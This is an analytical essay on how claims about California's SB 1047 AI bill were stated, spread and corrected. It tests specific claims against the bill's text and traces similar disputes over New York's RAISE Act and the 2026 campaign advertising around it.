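The Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 by 11 votes to 3 on 15 August, and the amended text appeared on Monday 19 August. Anyone who looked up the bill that weekend would have found the 3 July version, which still contained the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division.

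They could also have found the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, in which Nathan Calvin went through the changes item by item and said the official text would follow "in the coming days". Anyone who read it knew that the perjury clause and the Division would be removed.

Opponents had good reason to wait for the actual wording instead of relying on a sponsor's summary. Calvin described the change to injunctions as a "simplification" that brought the bill closer to existing law. Readers couldn't have learned from this that the injunction clause would no longer require harm or imminent danger. The overview also left out an August change that made the bill stricter by extending the release rules to models that a company used internally for purposes beyond training and testing.

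An official explanation of the new text came even later. The first Assembly floor analysis of it is dated 21 August, according to the California Legislature's bill history. Members amended the bill again the next day, and a second analysis followed on 23 August, five days before the vote.

Lofgren and Eshoo's letter to the Assembly Speaker is dated Monday 19 August, but in it they thank Wiener and the Assembly for amendments made "yesterday", which was a Sunday. They most likely wrote it on Friday the 16th, the day after the committee vote, and sent it on Monday. If so, they finished analysing the amendments before the amended bill was in print, and the Speaker received their analysis on the first day that anyone could check it against the printed text.

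### How old criticism stayed in circulation

Lofgren's claim about guidance is the easiest to trace from one document to the next. Before her letter, Rob Sherman of Meta had already told lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist" (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024). "Rely on" is vague enough to be defensible, but Lofgren used "adhere", which implies a specific legal duty, and her version spread.

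Two days after Lofgren's letter, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) praised her and cited her point as a reason for its own opposition. Its president, Maria Salinas, was quoted as objecting that companies would have to adhere to industry guidance "and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not yet exist". NIST does exist, and Congress founded it in 1901 under another name. The quotation is evidently a shortened version of Lofgren's sentence, missing the word that connected the guidance to NIST.

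Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*, published on a San Jose website, said Lofgren had "pointed out" that the bill made companies comply with guidelines nobody had developed. This wording presented voluntary guidance as mandatory and treated a disputed claim as fact. On 9 August, CalChamber Alert ran Lofgren's letter together with Li's article, so its readers got the kill-switch claim from two apparently separate authorities.

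Opponents continued to cite the letters after the bill was amended. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, drew on the members' letter in its 30 August request for a veto. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter and Khanna's 13 August statement. Both sources were real and came from members of Congress with some claim to expertise, but neither could have taken account of the amended text printed on 19 August. A footnote to a congressional letter looks like strong evidence, and few readers check its date against the bill's history.

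Petitions have a different problem, because their wording is hard to change once people have signed. The campaign website behind the *Open Letter* offered a finished letter to Newsom and a form for adding one's name, and it kept adding signatures into September. (The site dates its last update to September 2023, five months before Wiener introduced the bill.) If the organisers had rewritten the letter after an amendment, they would have attached existing signatures to wording the signatories had not agreed to. The letter's main prediction, about investment, did not depend on any deleted clause. But a petition against the perjury penalty would have kept collecting signatures after Wiener had accepted the objection.

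Engine's letter to Wiener of 6 August called the bill the "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act", a title the Legislature had dropped in April. The heading was probably left over from an earlier draft or an old file. An outdated title is a reason to check whether a document's criticisms still apply, but it doesn't justify dismissing them. Engine's argument about the fine-tuning threshold concerned a power that entered the bill in June and was still there.

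Law firms and news outlets usually described the bill once and did not update their descriptions. Foley & Lardner's July note still described "reasonable assurance" and the Frontier Model Division after amendments had removed both, and the firm added only a note about the veto. Someone who found it in October would have concluded that Newsom had vetoed a bill containing them. Orrick, by contrast, warned readers in a note of 19 July that the Assembly might amend the bill further.

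Some outlets also repeated objections after the text they addressed had been amended. iSideWith, a site that matches voters with candidates, reposted a late-August news story in which the members' letter appears beside Elon Musk's endorsement of the bill. On 8 October, Roll Call quoted the line about certifying outcomes, seven weeks after amendments had removed the certification under penalty of perjury. The quotation was accurate, but reporting an old objection without its date makes it sound like a comment on the bill that Newsom vetoed.

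### What the critics could say in reply

In his open letter of 20 May, Wiener invited criticism from the AI community, saying that more than three months remained for feedback and amendments. People who responded by objecting to the shutdown definition were describing the text correctly, and he changed the definition two weeks later. Their criticism was useful, and it would be unfair to call them misinformed because the bill later improved.

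Several amendments answered only part of an objection.

| Objection | What changed | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers must be able to shut down copies they don't control | Limited to developer control, in stages from June to 22 August | Responsibility for the risks of modified copies |
| Officers could face perjury charges | Clause removed on 19 August | A signed annual statement assessing possible harms |
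| The bill creates a new regulator | Division removed on 19 August | A nine-member board with a veto over the rules |
| Companies must list specific tests before they have a model to test | Specific tests recorded before release | A testing procedure, written before training |
| Regulators could bring in small fine-tuners | $10 million minimum added on 19 August | Power to change the computing threshold above that minimum |

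Calvin accepted in his overview that developers often cannot specify their tests in advance because they test by trial and error. The final text let them record specific tests later, but still required them to identify a testing procedure before training and explain in detail how it dealt with modified models. A company could reasonably have called this an improvement and still objected that the procedure was due too early.

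In its 27 August letter, which NetChoice also published, the coalition took proper account of the amendments. It acknowledged that supporters had adopted several of them "in good faith" but argued that none could fix what it saw as the bill's basic problem, that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Whether that is a problem is debatable, but it was a fair description of every version of the bill.

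The California Chamber of Commerce letter ten days later is harder to defend. It objected to "unrealistic guarantees" and to liability "regardless of culpability". By then, most of the bill's safety duties required reasonable care, and a court would have had to consider the quality of a company's protocol and whether the company had followed it, which is largely a question of culpability. The coalition could have made a narrower and better complaint about the rule against releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, since that rule did not mention care. The letter's objection to the customer checks for large computing clusters did concern a provision still in the bill.

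### Corrections

Critics could have corrected their claims without weakening their arguments much. Lofgren could have written that developers would have to be able to shut down the models they ran themselves, that earlier versions of the bill had seemed to cover copies on other people's computers, and that the July wording left some doubt about whether those copies were still covered. She could also have written that developers must consider NIST's guidance, most of which was unfinished. Her case for further study would have been just as strong, and Wiener would have had less to dispute.

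Lofgren herself came closest to issuing a correction. In the 19 August letter, she and Eshoo acknowledged that the bill had changed substantially, praised the new public reporting requirements and attached a staff memo on the amendments. They no longer claimed that developers had to adhere to NIST's guidance, and they did not mention kill switches. The arguments they kept were mostly ones the amendments had not affected: that the science was immature, that the federal government should take the lead, and that the bill would push developers towards closed models. They did not tell the Speaker that any claim in the first letter had been wrong.

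Gandhi also asked the members to withdraw their opposition if the Assembly passed the bill. This went further than asking for a correction, since someone can be wrong about a clause and still have good reasons to oppose a bill. The eight members do not appear to have retracted any specific claim, and neither do Li, Midha or Y Combinator.

Tech Policy Press at first described a Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology in a tracker entry on the bill. It updated the entry as the bill moved through committees but did not revise that description. A later Tech Policy Press entry lists the main August changes, including the Division's removal and the new standard of care, so a reader could see what the bill now required and which older objections no longer applied.

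When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren stood by what she had written. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she repeats a point from her "letters on the matter", that any framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data. The statement also refers readers to the letter of 15 August.

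## How to tell a misrepresentation from a reasonable reading

By September 2024, supporters of SB 1047 were accusing its opponents of spreading misinformation, and some opponents replied that they understood the bill and disliked it. Both sides could be right about different people, or even about different statements by the same person.

### The accusation

Two days before the veto, Brookings published a commentary on four parts of the bill that it said opponents had misrepresented: how sure a developer had to be that a model was safe, what counted as perjury, which copies of a model the shutdown rule covered, and which companies had duties. The commentary accepted that some of the dispute came from "genuinely different philosophies" and that the bill had had real defects, but it also argued that false claims had changed the bill. For example, researchers at Caltech had called the required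 degree of confidence "virtually impossible", when the text at the time asked only for reasonable assurance. The commentary said this mistake had probably helped to get that standard removed.

The commentary is a good guide to opponents' errors, but it makes a few of its own, each of which favours the bill or makes its critics look more careless than they were. It said the Attorney General could now sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. The enrolled text required harm for fines but not for injunctions, and the harm did not have to be critical. The commentary also described the early shutdown rule as "unambiguously" limited to models the developer controlled, although the February definition referred to machines held by "a person". It criticised Andreessen Horowitz for writing that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", but the July text set only a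 minimum amount of computing for fine-tuning, not a minimum cost.

In his first guide, *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he was generally against California acting like the federal government, even in a good cause. By August he firmly supported the bill, and his last guide sorted opponents' points into false claims, claims that an amendment had made moot, and real objections. He thought someone could reasonably oppose the bill if they did not believe in catastrophic harm from AI, rejected regulation on principle, or wanted AI companies to carry on even where negligence might enable a catastrophe. He accepted that others might honestly estimate its costs to be higher than he did. He accused a16z and Meta of leading a campaign to "knowingly spread false information", but sympathised with the many people it had confused.

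### Dean Ball's reply

Dean Ball is a good test of whether the opposition depended on falsehoods, because he stayed up until one in the morning reading the bill when it came out. His early summaries still overstated what it required. Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024) reproduces an April email in which he described the bill's basic mechanism as making developers "guarantee", under penalty of perjury, that their models had no hazardous capability. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple under threat of jail. The determination he was describing was optional, and its standard was lower than a guarantee.

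By August he was mostly arguing about things the bill did contain. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he predicted that the new board's safety guidance would be treated as rules whatever its legal status. He had hoped that a company's safety plan would largely decide whether it was liable, but the final text made the plan only one of several factors for a court to weigh, and he feared this would mean strict liability in practice. He also pointed out that open-weight developers would have to say in their annual compliance statements that their safeguards were weaker than those of closed models, and he expected others to use this against them.

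These are forecasts, and the one about the annual statement is a good one. But although Ball read the bill closely, the analogy that opens the same essay gets it wrong. He imagined a law "just like SB 1047" in 1984 that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with a computer. SB 1047 would not have made anyone responsible for every harm.

Ball more carefully separated the bill's text from his own predictions in October, on a podcast about the veto, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who admitted to liking open-source AI on almost ideological grounds, said he had read the bill as having "basically banned open source", partly because of the kill switch. Ball pointed out that the drafters had removed that requirement for open-source models. He then repeated his prediction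 that open models in three or four years would not be compatible with the bill.

### How a court reads an unclear law

California judges start with the ordinary meaning of a law's words. If the law defines a word, they use that definition, even an odd one. They read each clause together with the rest of the law and avoid readings that make some of its words redundant. If the meaning is still unclear, they consider the law's purpose and legislative history, and they try to avoid absurd results. The California Supreme Court set out most of these rules in *Dyna-Med v. Fair Employment and Housing Commission* (1987). For SB 1047, the evidence of purpose would have included the Legislature's findings and the June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

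Wiener's own assurances about the bill would have counted for much less. In *California Teachers Association v. San Diego Community College District* (1981), the same court declined to rely on a legislator's account of what he had meant by a bill, because nobody could know whether the colleagues who voted for it had meant the same. Wiener's letter of July 2024 would have been weak evidence for the same reason. Critics who would not rely on his word about the shutdown rule and wanted him to change the text were being sensible.

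These methods rule out many readings but don't always leave just one. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, conceded in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* that "reasonable care" was vague, which he called "both a bug and a feature". But Kevin Frazier, another law professor on the October podcast, recalled Wiener insisting that the language was not ambiguous. Rozenshtein answered that people who write bills often find them clearer than their readers do.

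One commenter on Zvi's LessWrong guide doubted that judges would follow the text, and expected the state's Supreme Court to interpret "critical harm" in whatever way seemed "politically convenient". Another offered to bet that the court would rule that "the law says what it says". That bet looks sound for the parts of the definition that named weapons and dollar amounts, but riskier for the clause on other grave harms.

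### What a company's lawyer does with the same clause

A judge picks the best reading. A company's lawyer also has to plan for the worst one that a judge might plausibly pick.

Suppose a company wants to publish a model's weights, and its lawyer estimates a 10% chance that a court would apply the shutdown rule to downloaded copies. If losing that case would cost $300 million, the expected loss is $30 million. Spending $5 million to avoid the problem makes sense, even though the lawyer thinks that reading of the rule is probably wrong. The company has to act before an appeals court settles what the new law means, which can take years.

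Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a court would read SB 1047 as requiring a kill switch for downloaded copies of a model. Warning that a court *might* require one is sound advice, and it is also useful to tell the bill's author, who can fix the wording. But if a trade group turns that advice into a claim that the bill *does* require one, it is asserting something the lawyer thought was 90% likely to be false.

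### Four questions to ask

Anyone checking a claim about a bill can put four questions to it, using the text in print on the day of the claim.

1. Does any clause support it?
2. Does it leave out a definition or condition that would change what the audience believes?
3. Does it present a possible outcome as a certain one?
4. Did the speaker repeat it after someone pointed out the text that contradicts it?

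A claim about the text is false if no clause supports it, whatever the other answers are. A claim that leaves out a limiting definition can mislead people just as badly, even if every word is technically true. Certainty matters because most serious objections to SB 1047 were predictions, and a fair prediction becomes a false statement when someone presents it as a term of the bill. Repetition is evidence about how much care the speaker took, not about whether the claim is true.

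Each question needs some judgement. Every summary leaves something out, which is why the test mentions the audience. Leaving out that the $100 million threshold would rise with inflation harms nobody, but founders who never hear about the threshold will think the bill covers them. Opponents did not have to take Wiener's word on what the bill would do, so a correction should count only if it points to something anyone can look up. Repeating an objection is fine if nobody has answered it. Ball said critics spent much of 2024 repeating themselves because the bill's backers would not change its core provisions until the very end.

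The test also doesn't measure whether a claim is informative. "This bill could harm innovation" passes because it is too vague to misrepresent the bill, but it gives a legislator almost nothing to weigh.

None of the questions can show that someone lied, because a lie requires the speaker to believe the statement is false. Evidence of that would be something like an internal email or a private remark that contradicts the public one. Mowshowitz's guide uses the word "knowingly" but offers no such evidence. Repeating a claim after being corrected doesn't prove lying either, since stubborn or busy people also do that. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for talk by people who do not care whether it is true, and that probably describes some campaign material better than "lying" does.

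### Three claims put to the test

Y Combinator's claim that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" was a clear misstatement. The bill's perjury clause made the claim sound plausible, but nothing in the bill or the Penal Code made a wrong prediction punishable by jail. "Could" is a fair hedge when a speaker is unsure whether something will happen, but this could not have happened under any reading of the law.

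Chamber of Progress said that a developer who failed to imagine every bad outcome might end up "being charged with perjury". This wording is slightly safer, because prosecutors do charge people they cannot convict. But a charge still requires some reason to think the signer lied, and failing to imagine an outcome doesn't provide one.

Y Combinator does not appear to have withdrawn its claim, though leaving an old letter uncorrected is less serious than repeating the claim. Andreessen Horowitz responded better to the same correction. It conceded Wiener's main point and moved to a narrower argument that the bill's text could support.

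Engine warned that regulators might lower the fine-tuning threshold until it caught small companies. This was a defensible reading, because the July text gave regulators that power and set no minimum cost. Engine also did not present the outcome as certain. Mowshowitz's guide lists a stronger version of the claim, that the government "can and will" set the threshold arbitrarily low, under "Moot or False". The August amendments made the claim moot, but earlier warnings that this could happen were not false.

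The hard case is Fei-Fei Li's statement in August that the bill required a kill switch, which she thought would devastate open-source AI. Mowshowitz wrote that people who say open models cannot meet the shutdown rule are "either misinformed or lying", but Brookings found it "ambiguous" whether Li had misrepresented the bill.

Brookings was closer to the truth, because the July definition was loosely worded. A judge would probably still have rejected Li's reading, since it would have made the limit on derivatives pointless for unmodified copies. But a careful lawyer for Meta would have treated her reading as a risk until the Legislature closed the gap later that month.

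Li should have told her readers that her interpretation was open to dispute. She stated as fact that the bill required the switch, and few of them were going to look up the definition. The committee had publicly denied the claim in June, but there is no evidence that she had seen the denial. Her reading was tenable, though weaker than the alternative, so calling it a fabrication would be unfair.

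### Why technical bills are easy to get wrong

Mowshowitz mentions an informal survey in which only about 25% of people were confident that nobody could lower SB 1047's $100 million threshold without a new law. This evidence is anecdotal, but the threshold is the most important limit in the bill. He also thought that most people in the debate had never examined legal language so closely, and that this was why an ordinary legal word like "reasonable" alarmed them.

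The bill's meaning also depended mostly on its definitions. To find out what a full shutdown was, a reader had to look up "full shutdown", then "covered model derivative", then "covered model", and then work out what 10^26 operations would cost. A mistake at any of these steps could lead the reader to the opposite conclusion.

Short claims such as "The bill requires a kill switch" leave out these details, and an accurate version would be too long for a campaign advertisement. In early August, it would have been that a company spending over $100 million to train a model must be able to turn off the copies it controls, and that one phrase in the bill leaves some doubt about other copies.

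There is some evidence that false claims spread further than true ones. In a 2018 study in *Science*, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that people were 70% more likely to repost the false ones. Fact-checkers had already judged each story, so the study applies less clearly to half-true readings of a bill. But much of the argument about SB 1047 took place on Twitter. Mowshowitz, in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, recalled that the bill drew little attention until a burst of objections there and on Substack. Scott Alexander joked in Astral Codex Ten that the supposed ban had grown from open-source AI to all AI to anything "more complicated than a toaster".

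Supporters also simplified their descriptions of the bill. Mowshowitz's article opens by saying the bill would make companies "take steps to guarantee" that their models are safe. Brookings later objected to opponents' use of "guarantee," among other words.

The closest precedent is the "death panel" claim of 2009. A health bill in Congress would have paid doctors to discuss end-of-life care with patients who wanted to, and Sarah Palin, the former governor of Alaska, wrote that officials would decide whether people deserved care. Like the jail claim, hers was based on a real clause but left out the key condition that the discussions were voluntary. That month, the Pew Research Center found that 86% of Americans had heard the claim and about three in ten of those believed it. Congress dropped the clause. Brookings suspected that misrepresentation had similarly contributed to the removal of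 SB 1047's "reasonable assurance" standard, though Anthropic and others had also asked for changes on the merits.

Corrections help some people. When Brendan Nyhan, Jason Reifler and Peter Ubel showed people a fact-check of the death-panel claim, belief fell among those who disliked Palin but rose among her most politically knowledgeable supporters. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later ran larger experiments on dozens of other topics and found almost no cases where a correction strengthened the false belief.

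### The same claims in New York

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, the bill required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, barred them from releasing a model if their own tests showed it was unreasonably dangerous, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation.

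Two of the most disputed claims about SB 1047, those about jail and a kill switch, mostly faded in the debate over New York's bill. Neither the AI Alliance's letter to the legislature's leaders (2025) nor American Innovators Network's campaign page, *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, mentions them. The New York bill gave little basis for either claim, since its penalties were civil and it had no shutdown rule. The claims about startups, open source and companies leaving the state all came back.

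American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, falsely told New Yorkers that "every startup will eventually be covered", reasoning that the $100 million threshold counted a company's costs over its entire life, including all its research. The threshold did add up spending on more than one model. But Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary, describes two limits that the group's page left out. Only the computing used to train *frontier* models counted, and a company also had to have trained at least one. An ordinary startup could therefore operate indefinitely without any spending that counted toward the threshold.

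The page also warned that the bill covered "distilled" models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, if they cost just $5 million. Those models did count as frontier models, but the page left out that the duties applied only to developers who had spent over $100 million on frontier models in total, which is equivalent to about 20 distilled models at $5 million each.

The AI Alliance made the open-source claim more carefully than people had in 2024, forecasting that New York's bill "would likely serve as a de facto ban" on releasing large open models in the state. But its letter stated that open-source developers would be liable for "scenarios they cannot prevent", which contradicts the complaint it had just made that their responsibility depended on what they could reasonably foresee and prevent. The letter also described the uses that developers had to assess as "indefinite", although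 the State Senate's text set the bar for a critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

The advertising reached many more people than the letter. Transformer found that American Innovators Network's Google advertisements against the bill had appeared more than 6 million times. The group warned in an advertisement on X that overregulation could wipe out "thousands" of technology jobs in New York, while its campaign page said "hundreds of thousands" of jobs were at risk. The page gives no source for its figure, and no clause of the bill could show how many jobs would be lost.

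Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, published a list of "misleading claims" it expected from industry groups, with replies. Its replies on startups and open source were largely accurate, though it described the bill as applying only to "very large companies". Transformer pointed out that the bill could also apply to a firm with no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence. Encode also wrote that the bill "only requires developers to report" on how they test for severe risks, which left out the rule against releasing a dangerous model. Wiener had made a similar omission in 2024.

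Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Her office announced that the agreed version would create an oversight office inside New York's Department of Financial Services. Encode's statement that the bill created "no new regulatory bodies" was true in June but was now out of date.

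### Pre-emption and the 2026 campaign

In the fight over whether federal law should override state AI laws, the argument moved away from particular clauses. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reports that companies failed twice in 2025 to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and that President Trump then took executive action against state laws. The main claim was the one OpenAI had made against SB 1047, that differing state laws would create an unworkable patchwork. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), a fact-check by a consumer group that favours regulation, quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer's prediction, which proved correct for frontier AI, that California and New York would take the lead in shaping national AI policy.

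Supporters of pre-emption often cited the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025. That number was about right, but most bills fail, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted roughly 100 measures that states adopted that year, on subjects including deepfakes and government purchasing. The argument that states are creating a patchwork of laws is also weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, since New York agreed to move its law towards California's.

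Election advertising had even less to do with what the laws required. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, ran for Congress in 2026. The main advertiser against him was Leading the Future, a group of political committees whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025) quotes its leaders saying that his legislation would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, which is a forecast about a law covering a handful of companies. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) puts the group's spending against him at $7.6 million. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent over $10 million supporting him.

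The advertisement whose accuracy Bores formally challenged was about his work at the data company Palantir. According to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026), it accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE", the immigration enforcement agency. His time at Palantir overlapped with the company's ICE contract, but he said he had never worked on it, and his campaign sent a letter demanding that the group behind the advertisement withdraw it. The overlap alone does not show that he built or sold technology for ICE.

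His supporters also overstated things. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post by a donor, claims that the attack advertisements avoided mentioning AI safety because the group's position was so unpopular. That fits the ICE advertisement, but NOTUS reports that the first advertisement attacked his stance on regulating AI. The post also describes the group as "sponsored by Palantir", although the known donor was one of Palantir's founders rather than the company itself.

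Bores lost the primary in June. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, so the result is poor evidence of what voters thought of the law.
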